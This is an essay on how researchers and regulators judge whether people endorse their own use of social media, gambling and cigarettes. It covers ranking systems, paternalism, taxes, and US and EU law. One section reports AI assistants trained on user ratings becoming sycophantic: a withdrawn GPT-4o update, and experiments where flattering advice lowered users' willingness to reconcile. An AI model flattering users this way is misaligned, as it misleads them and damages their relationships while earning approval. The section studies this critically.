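People can also feel happier after a change without approving of it. A contented smoker who quits because of the price may feel better within a year and still resent the government for interfering. The study provides evidence about welfare, and it bears on endorsement only by making it less likely that people who smoke are carrying out their own considered plans.

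### When people would rather the product didn't exist

The methods so far test for a conflict within one person. But someone can feel no conflict about using a product and still dislike the situation that makes it worth using. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on going without TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students had a reason to be honest because their answers could affect what they were paid.

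| Who leaves the platform for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student, while the researchers also ask the others to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| The student and everyone else in the study at the university | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

An economist would normally use the first row to measure how much TikTok benefits its users, but the last row implies that it harms them. If we set the value of a campus without TikTok at $0, the average user is at −$24 when everyone uses it, and would fall another $55 to −$79 if she alone left. She uses TikTok because being the only one who doesn't would be worse.

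*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), the journal article on this experiment, points out that the usual measures miss the problem because they take everyone else's use as given. Like the man in the well, these users choose the best option they have but are not content with their situation. Benjamin Handel, one of the researchers, adds in The Hamilton Project's *Understanding the costs of social media* (2026) that companies can increase demand for a product by making life without it worse.

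Someone who uses Instagram but wishes the whole campus would switch it off doesn't necessarily lack self-control. She may decide at breakfast to use it that evening, use it for exactly as long as she planned, and think the next day that she was right to. She wouldn't pay for a limit on her own phone, because it would only leave her out. Among users who wished the whole campus would switch off, 76 per cent of those on Instagram and 40 per cent of those on TikTok said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out. The woman who watches videos alone at midnight may lack self-control instead, and the next video would still start if all her friends deleted the app.

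Only 5 per cent of participants said they would prefer a world without Maps, so students weren't simply condemning every app the researchers mentioned. But the two ways of asking about social media gave different results. Judging by their payments, 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would be better off if the platform were shut down on their campus for four weeks. Asked directly, 33 per cent of TikTok users and 57 per cent of Instagram users said they would prefer to live in a world without the platform. A four-week shutdown on one campus is different from a world that never had the app, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely on either figure alone.

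A student who pays to have a platform switched off for the whole campus may also be thinking about other people. She may believe that TikTok is bad for her roommate, or dislike the way people film each other at parties. Bursztyn and colleagues found that students who didn't use the platforms were willing to pay more than users to have them switched off. These payments show that a product harms people who never chose it, but if a user pays for similar reasons, her payment may not reflect how she feels about her own use. Bursztyn and colleagues also warn that students may differ from older users and children.

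### Combining the methods

Each method has a characteristic error, and some of the errors run in opposite directions.

| Method | What it can detect | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about ideal use | A gap between what people do and what they approve of | They ignore what they would have to give up, or repeat respectable opinions |
| Sampling desires through the day | Conflict at the time | It misses people who aren't thinking about what they do, and doesn't show which side they endorse |
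| Asking about regret | Disapproval once the costs are known | People blame their choices for bad luck |
| Offering limits or penalties | Willingness to restrict oneself | People accept out of confusion or politeness, and refuse because they want flexibility |
| Asking what people would pay for an incentive to change | How much they value a push | It misses people who don't know they have a problem |
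| Paying people to stop | Whether they can stop, and how strong the habit is | Researchers mistake a habit for an unwanted habit |
| Tracking happiness when the price rises | Whether people feel better when the habit costs more | Researchers mistake feeling better for approval |
| Asking about a world without the product | A trap between people | Answers include opinions about what others should do |

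Combining two methods adds little if they share a weakness. If a person says she uses her phone too much because that seems like the responsible answer, she will probably also say she regrets it. The evidence is more convincing if she says she wants to cut down, keeps to a limit for months when nobody is checking, and is satisfied with the lower level once she has lived with it. The phone study comes close to this. Its payments and limits improved people's own reports of their phone use and well-being two to three times as much among those who were initially more interested in cutting down as among the rest.

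Researchers can also add a question to which a sincere person should answer no. Carrera and colleagues did this with the contract to exercise less, and Bursztyn and colleagues did something similar with Maps. If people accept the opposite commitment about as often as the real one, we learn little from their accepting the real one. By asking people their price for leaving alone and their price for leaving together, researchers can distinguish those who can't keep to their own plans from those who are waiting for everyone else to go. For products like betting, where people may be wrong about the costs, researchers need to compare people's forecasts with their results before treating approval as informed.

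For the woman with the phone, a convincing test would take a few weeks. Each afternoon she would write down how long she wanted to watch that night. On randomly chosen nights, her phone would stop the videos at that point. She would report how she felt about the evening twice, once the next morning and again after a weekend when she had slept well. At the end she could keep the limit for a small fee. If she paid, left it on through the following month and still thought on her rested days that it was right to stop, there would be little reason to say she endorsed watching for two hours. If she switched it off, knowing from her own records how long she would watch and how tired she would be, it would be harder to believe that she only wanted one video.

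## Can ranking systems and AI assistants be built to serve what people endorse?

Testing one woman in this way would take weeks. The company that runs her feed has to choose her next video almost instantly, and it knows little about most users except what they did with earlier videos. Its ranking system, the program that decides what each person sees and in what order, therefore usually works by predicting engagement. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that in April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of behaviour, such as replying to a tweet or staying on it for at least two minutes.

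A system trained on such records learns the crudest form of revealed preference. Economists who study shoppers know the prices and what else each shopper could have afforded. A feed's records show that the woman stayed for another video, but not that she gave up sleep for it or whether she thought about leaving. Watch time also depends partly on a video's length, as *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) points out.

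More data of the same kind wouldn't settle what she wants. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that nobody can work out both a person's preferences and how rational she is from her behaviour alone, without assumptions about value. Two hours of viewing fit a woman who reasons well and loves the videos equally as well as one who reasons badly and would rather sleep.

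### One user, two systems

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, ask what happens if a company wants its users to be happy but judges their happiness by engagement. In their model, each user has an impulsive system and a deliberating system. If a video tempts the impulsive system, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. If it doesn't, the deliberating system decides whether she continues.

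Let v be the average value of a video to the deliberating system while it still wants to watch, and W the value of what she could otherwise do in that time. After each video there is a chance q that the deliberating system wants more. Once it has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to it, but she keeps watching for as long as each video tempts her, which happens with chance p. On average,

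videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

considered benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In each formula, the first term covers the videos she wants and the second covers those she watches after she has had enough. The deliberating system also decides whether to open the app, and it keeps her off the app if the expected benefit is negative.

Suppose v = 2 and W = 1.

| Videos on offer | q | p | Wanted | Unwanted | Total watched | Considered benefit |
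|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More tempting | 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Very tempting | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 18/19 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 19 | 19 |

Making the videos more tempting nearly doubles engagement but removes nine-tenths of the benefit, whereas making them interesting for longer produces a session of the same length and nearly doubles the benefit. A company that records only session length can't distinguish the two changes. If it kept making the videos more tempting, engagement would rise until p reached about 0.91, when a visit would be worth nothing to her, and beyond that point she would abruptly quit.

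Temptation isn't always bad for her, because what tempts people may also be good. Suppose the value of a video rises with its pull, so that v = 2 + 0.4p. Her benefit then rises from 10 to 11 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, but falls to 4.6 when p reaches 0.9. Even without temptation, engagement can also be a poor guide if people need a long series of instructional videos to learn what one short video could have taught them. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement is a good guide when no content is very tempting and all of it has roughly equal value. They compare this to a host who refills the salad bowl whenever it is empty, but doing the same with potato chips may not be good for the guests.

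The model assumes that the deliberating system's preferences are the user's real ones, which people who think the woman is most herself at midnight would reject. It also assumes she correctly foresees how long temptation will keep her watching. If p were 0.95, she would watch 29 videos and be worse off by 9, so in the model she stays away. But a woman who opens the app each night expecting to watch only the ten videos she wants would keep coming back.

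Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they want to spend on a platform and comparing the answer with how much they actually spend. The difference would help show how tempting the content is. It would be a poor target, though, since a company could reduce it to zero by driving everyone away.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues compared the tweets Twitter's ranking system selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 people who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking system would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants judged all these tweets in random order, saying what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets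 like it.

The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers ordinarily vary.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
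| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with the newest tweets first. So for political tweets, what held people's attention differed from what they said they wanted. But participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, so the audit doesn't show that ranking by engagement serves people badly in general.

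The researchers then simulated a different ranking. They gave each of a person's roughly twenty tweets a score of 1 if she wanted to see more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, and kept the ten with the highest scores. These tweets were happier than Twitter's selection, and less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile.

The drawback was that people had reduced the hostility mostly by removing tweets by their political opponents and attacks on their own side, while attacks on their opponents remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced the hostility without showing people more of their own side. That improvement came from the researchers' judgement about what a feed should contain, as well as from what users had asked for.

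Because the simulation drew on only twenty tweets, half of them selected by the engagement ranking, it can't show what would happen if a platform searched all its tweets. A wider search might find polite tweets by opponents that people would welcome. Wanting more tweets of a certain kind is also not enough for reflective endorsement. A man may want every tweet that mocks the other party and still dislike how one-sided his feed has become.

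### Asking at scale

Platforms seldom ask users what they think of a post, and few users answer when asked. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou that asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5 per cent of views. Fewer than 2 per cent of those questions get a response, which is less than one answer for every 10,000 views. To keep the far more plentiful behavioural data from outweighing these answers, the researchers trained a separate part of the ranking model on them.

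In a week-long randomised test in two settings, satisfied answers rose by 0.5 and 0.9 per cent, and watch time rose by about half a per cent in both. So a company can sometimes improve satisfaction without losing engagement. But the question appears while the video is playing, once someone has watched seven seconds or half of it, so the woman could be satisfied with each of thirty videos and still regret spending the evening watching them. Li and colleagues also argue that the answers are valid because satisfied viewers engaged more with the videos, but that check can't help when people's judgement of a video differs from what their behaviour suggests.

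In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to draw out more considered wishes. They had 400 people describe the feed they would like on the social network Bluesky. An AI interviewer then asked some of them what the feed was for and which kinds of post would help or spoil it. Of those interviewed, 48 per cent preferred the feed built from the interview, and 29 per cent preferred the one built from their original description. People who revised their description without an interviewer were almost evenly split between the original and revised feeds. This suggests that people's first description of what they want is often incomplete. The study didn't compare either feed with one ranked by engagement.

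Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, put the questions in the feed. Their browser extension for YouTube Shorts detects, for example, when someone dislikes a video after watching several similar ones, and asks whether she wants to avoid that topic. If she asks for more of something, the extension searches for suitable videos, then plays and likes them in the background so that YouTube's system responds as if she had done so. It can also insert or remove videos directly.

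In a ten-day trial of Compass with fifteen people, videos that participants had asked to see more of made up 49.3 per cent of the feed for those using Compass, compared with 20.3 per cent for those who had to open a separate page to change their settings. One person in the comparison group forgot that the page existed. The difference in how far participants felt their time was well spent wasn't statistically significant, and Barua and colleagues call their results suggestive. Participants mostly asked for topics, such as Beatles history, and seldom mentioned compulsive use, so a feed that matched their requests could still keep someone up until one in the morning.

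In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a much larger experiment, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 people to the usual ranking or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. The alternatives promoted posts that the researchers thought would inform people or bring opponents together. Taken together, they reduced hostility between parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. People given the alternatives spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X. They reported more negative experiences on the platforms, and their well-being didn't measurably change. The new rankings may have been good for the country, but the experiment provides little evidence that users preferred them on reflection.

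### When the system changes what it measures

A ranking system can also change the preferences it is trying to predict. Suppose a man likes cookery, chess and politics equally, and a system guesses correctly a third of the time which he will click on. If it shows him politics until he cares about little else, he becomes more predictable, and it may guess correctly nine times out of ten. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) notes that a company would find it hard to tell from the results whether the system had learned about its users or changed them.

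The evidence they cite for this effect comes from simulations, but the problem affects real measurements too. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, so even the newest-first list in their audit partly reflected the system they were auditing.

One proposed remedy is to rank posts by the tastes a person would have if she had never used the system. Another is to penalise the system for changing her tastes in ways that random recommendations wouldn't have. Ashton and Franklin object that people welcome some changes. A woman who came to love jazz through recommendations would be annoyed if the system treated her new taste as damage and steered her back to what she used to listen to.

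Ashton and Franklin argue that to separate welcome changes in people's preferences from unwelcome ones, a system must know their meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. These include Frankfurt's second-order desires. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, so he might welcome a system that slowly changed his taste. People also have preferences about how they change. He might be glad to learn to like mushrooms from a good cook but resent learning it from advertisements disguised as recipes. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could tell people how a recommendation is likely to affect them and ask for consent, much as film ratings warn viewers before they watch.

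Franklin and colleagues are right that a record of how people's tastes changed can't show whether the change was welcome. But their proposal needs a system that can forecast its own effects on people, and they admit that the system might also change the meta-preferences it was supposed to respect. The man whose drug made him glad of his craving, for example, would have consented to every further dose. Asking people about a change before it begins would avoid this problem, although something else may have shaped their earlier wishes. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, someone who vaguely wishes she liked opera may not want to hear it every evening.

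### Assistants that agree with their users

AI assistants raise the same problem when companies train them on users' ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In tests before the release, users had seemed to like the new version.

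In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues had people consult an AI model about conflicts with others. People given a model that tended to side with them rated its answers as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again than people given a less flattering model. The people given the flattering model were also less willing to repair the conflict, perhaps partly because its answers mentioned the other person less often.

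Asking people what they thought didn't solve the problem here, because they sincerely gave high ratings to advice that made them less likely to make peace. They might have withdrawn their approval if they had learned that the model would have sided with the other person too. The experiments measured whether people expected to use the model again, so they provide weaker evidence about whether flattery makes people dependent over months.

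AI companies' published aims come closer to reflective endorsement than ratings do. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) accept reliance on an assistant if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn to write it herself. OpenAI wrote of an earlier version of its counterpart, the Model Spec, that its models should "empower users to make their own best decisions". OpenAI also says that models should follow a chain of command made up of instructions from the company, developers and users, even when some people might disagree with the result. Its reason is that it values human autonomy and doesn't want its own view of what is good for society to decide which instructions a model obeys.

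An instruction is a better guide than a click to what a person endorses, because the person has put a wish into words. But people may not endorse everything they ask for, such as a man who asks every evening to be told that his quarrel with his brother was his brother's fault. Documents such as Anthropic's constitution state what companies want from their models, and Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals". These documents are not evidence that users endorse how much they rely on the models.

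A company could look for that evidence by randomly giving some users a less flattering model for several months. It could then ask both groups which advice they were glad they took, and whether they were still speaking to the people they had asked the model for advice about.

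## What may others do when people act against what they endorse?

A company that found its users regretted what it gave them could still leave the product unchanged, since regretted use also brings in money. Somebody else would then have to decide whether to step in. Even if a month of careful tests showed that the woman with the phone doesn't endorse watching for two hours, it wouldn't follow that her flatmate may take the phone away at midnight, or that her government may tax or ban the feed.

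### Reasons to leave people alone

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to other people. Her own good isn't a sufficient reason, partly because she knows and cares more about her own life than any official does. But Mill allowed some interference that serves what a person already wants. If a man sets out across an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Once he knows the danger, he may cross.

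The philosopher Joel Feinberg built a theory on cases like this in *Harm to Self* (1986). He accepted soft paternalism, which protects people from choices that ignorance, pressure, drugs or exhaustion have made less than voluntary, or stops them briefly to find out whether a choice is voluntary. He rejected hard paternalism, which overrules voluntary choices for the person's own good. Feinberg thought the more dangerous a choice is, the more voluntary it has to be. By this standard, a message at midnight asking the woman whether she wants to go on is easy to justify, but locking her phone isn't.

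However, people can voluntarily do what they don't endorse. A smoker who knows the risks and could stop may condemn his habit and still have every right to keep his cigarettes. His disapproval matters more once he asks a friend to hide the packet, because she is then carrying out his decision. If he later demands it back, her refusal is easier to justify if he told her beforehand to ignore him, as Odysseus told his crew.

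Sometimes people need a law to get what they want. In his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill imagined workers who would all rather work nine hours a day than ten, but each would lose out by being the only one to go home early. A legal limit would give them the shorter day they all prefer. The students who would pay to have TikTok switched off for the whole campus are in a similar position. A shutdown would help them without correcting anyone's preferences, although it would also cut off the roughly 40 per cent of users who wouldn't gain from it.

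Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein would let governments steer people if refusing is easy. In *Nudge* (2008) they propose arranging choices to make people better off "as judged by themselves", for example by displaying fruit where a diner like Joe will see it first. They point out that the cafeteria has to put the food somewhere, but that doesn't tell the manager which of Joe's conflicting judgements to follow.

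Robert Sugden replies in *The Community of Advantage* (2018) that nobody needs to choose between them. What matters to him is that people have opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want, even briefly. He thinks they can regard all their choices as their own even if those choices are inconsistent. This is a good answer to a planner who claims to know the real Joe, but it is less helpful when someone asks for a restriction. If the woman wants her phone to lock at eleven, she is asking for fewer opportunities at midnight, when she may want them back.

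### Taxing the harm people neglect

Economists have long proposed taxing activities that harm other people, such as pollution. Gruber and Köszegi extended the idea to internalities, the harms people cause their later selves and neglect when choosing.

Let v be the pleasure of a cigarette after the smoker has paid the shop for it, h the harm it does later, and β the share of that harm she counts when the time comes. She plans to smoke only if v is greater than h, but when the moment arrives she smokes if v is greater than βh. A tax t that she pays on the spot changes this condition to

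v − t > βh.

Her behaviour matches her plan when

t = (1 − β)h,

because the condition then becomes v > h again. The tax equals the part of the harm that she neglects. For the smoker with present bias, who counts half of a later harm of 10, it is 5. The cigarette worth 6 that she used to give in to is then worth only 1 to her, so she turns it down, as she had planned. A cigarette worth 12 is still worth smoking, by her plan and on the day. The timing of the payment matters, too. If the tax came on a bill next month, she would count only half of it, and it would have to be 10.

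A contented smoker who already counts all the harm has nothing to correct, but he also pays the tax. Without it, he smokes whenever v is above 10. With a tax of 5, he smokes only when v is above 15, so he gives up some cigarettes that were worth having. To compare his loss with her gain, suppose each can choose from cigarettes that are evenly spaced by the pleasure they give, one per unit. A tax of 1 stops her from smoking one cigarette worth about 5.5, and skipping it leaves her 4.5 better off. The same tax stops him from smoking one worth about 10.5, and skipping it leaves him 0.5 worse off.

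| Tax | Gain to the smoker who counts half the harm | Loss to the contented smoker | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 9.4 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |

These figures leave out the tax on the cigarettes smokers still smoke, on the assumption that the government gives that money back. They also measure what is good for a smoker by her plan, not her choice on the day.

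One smoker smokes more than she planned, and another smokes as much as he planned. A small tax helps her far more than it harms him, because it stops the cigarettes that she most needs to avoid and that he will hardly miss. With one smoker of each kind, the best tax is 2.5. A tax of 5 would bring her smoking exactly back to her plan, but it would harm him as much as it helped her.

In a 2006 paper on "sin taxes", Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin found that such taxes can raise total welfare even if few people lack self-control. If the government shares out the revenue, people with self-control can also gain, provided they buy little of the taxed product. A contented heavy smoker loses, because he pays more in tax than he gets back. Gruber and Köszegi estimated that the best cigarette tax was at least a dollar a pack higher if smokers have present bias than if they are rational addicts. Mill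 would have objected to a tax meant only to discourage consumption, because he thought it amounted to a ban for anyone who couldn't afford the higher price. But he accepted that governments have to tax something, and thought they should start with what people can best spare.

A tax on hours in apps would be harder to defend than one on cigarettes. The phone study found that the amount of unwanted use varies enormously between people, and an hour of late-night videos would be taxed the same as an hour talking to a sister abroad.

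### Locks, limits, defaults and bans

Measures that people choose for themselves avoid this drawback. Under Britain's GAMSTOP scheme, a gambler can have every licensed online gambling company turn her away for six months, a year or five years, and she can't cancel early. If she tries to gamble during that time, the companies hold her to her earlier decision, with her permission. But the sports bettors who expected to break even would have seen no reason to sign up.

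| Measure | Whose judgement prevails | Cost to people who endorse their use | People it fails to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-exclusion | The person's own, when she signs | None | Those who see no problem or never sign |
| A limit she sets and can extend | Her own, after a pause | None | Those who extend it every night |
| A default she can change | The designer's, until she changes it | A little trouble | Those who change it back and regret it, or never notice it |
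| A tax | Her own, at a higher price | The tax, and some use they valued | Those who pay and carry on |
| A ban | The lawmaker's | Everything they valued in the product | Those who find a way round it |

Defaults can greatly change what people do. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported that when an American company began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically, far more of them saved, though everyone could still opt out. Some probably approved of saving and had never got round to it, while others may not have noticed that they were in the plan. We can't tell the two groups apart from participation figures alone.

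A ban is easiest to defend when it removes a deception. If a regulator bans winning fanfares on losing bets, contented gamblers miss at most the fanfare, and novices can see what they have lost. Banning slot machines altogether would also stop people who know the odds and enjoy an occasional evening at the casino. Removing the deception would do too little for someone like Mollie, who knew she would lose and kept playing, and self-exclusion would work only if she wanted to leave.

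### The verdict in Los Angeles

American courts have judged these products by the harm they do. In K.G.M. v. Meta, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta, which owns Instagram, and by Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in causing her harm. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Snapchat's parent company and TikTok had settled before the trial.

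A 1996 American law, Section 230, shields internet companies from liability for what other people post, so Kaley's lawyers concentrated on design. They argued that features such as autoplay could lead to longer and less intentional use, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Meta answered that she was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms, as Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports. The effects of design and content are hard to separate in one person's history, because an endless feed only holds people if it contains something they want to see. An experiment can separate them, as the Netflix study did by switching off autoplay without changing the programmes, but it can't show how a different app would have affected Kaley as a child.

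The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused in early June to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed on 7 July and YouTube on 13 July. The outcome could affect thousands of similar lawsuits, and courts have ruled both ways in related ones. In the view of a federal appeals court, Section 230 may protect a company from liability but doesn't make it immune from being sued (Law360, *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). In a separate case, a California appeals court declined to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts (Law360, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*).

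The jury's finding concerned negligence and harm, so it didn't depend on whether Kaley endorsed her own use. A user who enjoyed all of her use could in principle sue over the same injury. The woman who loses two hours' sleep would have a much weaker case, however much she regrets it.

### Europe's off switch

The European Union may soon require companies to act before anyone proves harm. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its proposal for a regulation on unfair commercial practices, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The proposal is not yet law. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have yet to take positions. The rules would apply a year after entering into force, and fines could reach 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

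Article 17 deals with addictive design. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI among the features it covers. *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), a report on the draft, adds notifications unrelated to the user's own activity, and explains that the AI rule concerns systems that simulate a relationship to keep people engaged. Services would have to let adults switch such features off. According to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026), the duty applies if a company designed a feature to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably have foreseen that effect. Regulators therefore wouldn't have to prove bad intentions, which play a large part in theories of manipulation.

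The think tank ITIF (2026) objects that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, and that "compulsive" or "excessive" use could describe any engaging medium, from books to television. ITIF is right that the evidence doesn't support calling most of these features "addictive". But an off switch can be justified without a diagnosis, because it is useful to anyone who watches more than they mean to. The word "excessive" is a bigger problem because it needs a standard. If the standard is the user's own plan, officials can test whether a feature makes people exceed it. But ITIF's worry about books is reasonable if officials set the standard by their own view of how much use is sensible.

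The Commission also considered having services keep these features off until a user turned them on. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, writes that the Commission rejected this in its impact assessment partly because of concerns about disrupting business models and consumer experience. She finds the reasoning hard to accept, and points out that 58 per cent of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design favoured an opt-in. That figure covers only people who already wanted EU action, so it is weak evidence of what everyone else prefers.

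The choice between the two rules is partly a choice between theories of endorsement. A lawmaker who requires only an off switch infers from the woman's leaving autoplay on that she accepts it. This inference has the usual weakness of revealed preference, since she may never have thought about the setting or known that it existed. A lawmaker who requires services to start with the feature off makes her decide whether to turn it on, so nobody can mistake her inattention for approval. Her decision may still fall short of reflective endorsement, since she might tap "yes" just to get rid of the question.

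Both rules will leave some people with a setting they don't want, so it matters how easily they can notice the mistake. If autoplay is off and the woman would like it on, the screen stops after one video and she has a reason to look for the setting. If it is on and she would rather it were off, she may realise this only at one in the morning, and then has to remember it the next day. This is a strong argument for starting with features that remove pauses turned off. The argument is weaker for streaks, because someone learning Portuguese might never discover that a streak would have helped her practise. It would be better for the app to ask her at the start, with neither answer already selected.

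The Commission's concern for consumer experience deserves some weight. Many viewers in the Netflix study wanted autoplay back, and a rule that caused them great trouble would be a bad one. The Commission's concern for business models is weaker. If a company lost money because users declined a feature when asked, it had been earning that money from use they wouldn't have chosen. The company could fairly complain only that some users had ignored the question, and requiring users to choose would solve that problem.

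Domínguez de Olazábal fears that off switches will become like cookie banners, with confusing controls that wear people out until they blame the law. The proposal would provide some protection against this by banning repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, also list a ban on interface designs that undermine the digital fairness rules. That ban ought to cover an off switch hidden six menus deep.

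Sibony and colleagues point out that another provision defines continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". A company could therefore break the law by unfairly distorting someone's decision to keep watching, even if she pays nothing. This provision fits the evidence better than the off switch does, because under it a person's decision to continue need not be a reliable sign of what she wants. Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether some features might be unlawful under the proposal's general rules even when users can turn them off. She wants lawmakers to make that clear, so that companies can't use the switch as a defence for manipulation.

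The Commission estimates that the whole proposal would prevent €13.7 billion a year in losses to consumers, including the value of lost time. According to 张, it would cost businesses about €678 million a year. But an hour spent watching videos is a loss only if the viewer would rather have spent it differently, so the estimate of consumer losses depends on how officials decided which hours those were.

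### Children

Mill limited his principle to adults, and most critics of paternalism do the same. A ten-year-old may have firm views about her tablet, but her considered judgement is still forming, and using the tablet may influence it. Feinberg argued in 1980 that adults hold some of a child's rights in trust until she can use them herself. He called these rights, taken together, her "right to an open future". On this view, parents and lawmakers should ask both whether she enjoys her habits now and whether they will leave her able to decide later how she wants to live.

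The Commission's separate proposal for children, the KIDS Act of September 2026, relies on age limits instead of switches. *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its stages. Children under 13 could watch only child-friendly videos, for at most an hour a day, through a parent-controlled account. At 13 and 14 they could have a parent-managed "mini account" with few contacts and the same daily limit. They could open their own accounts at 15, but infinite scrolling, reward tricks and night-time notifications would stay off until they were 18. Parliament and the member states must still approve the plan (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*).

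A girl whose parents keep her off a platform may be the only one in her class who isn't on it. An age limit for everyone avoids this, much as Mill's law would let the workers go home together. But such limits are hard to enforce without checking everybody's age. LaCasse, in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, reports privacy concerns and evidence that Australian teenagers have found fairly easy ways around their country's ban. According to 张, France's Constitutional Council blocked a ban for under-15s over free expression, privacy and age checks.

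Strict protection that ends at 18 also gives teenagers little practice in stopping on their own. If both proposals passed unchanged, a girl of 17 could not have an endless feed even if she wanted one. The day she turned 18, a service could switch it on without asking her, and it would stay on until she found the setting and turned it off. The case for asking her first is especially strong at that point, because she would be deciding before she had formed a habit.
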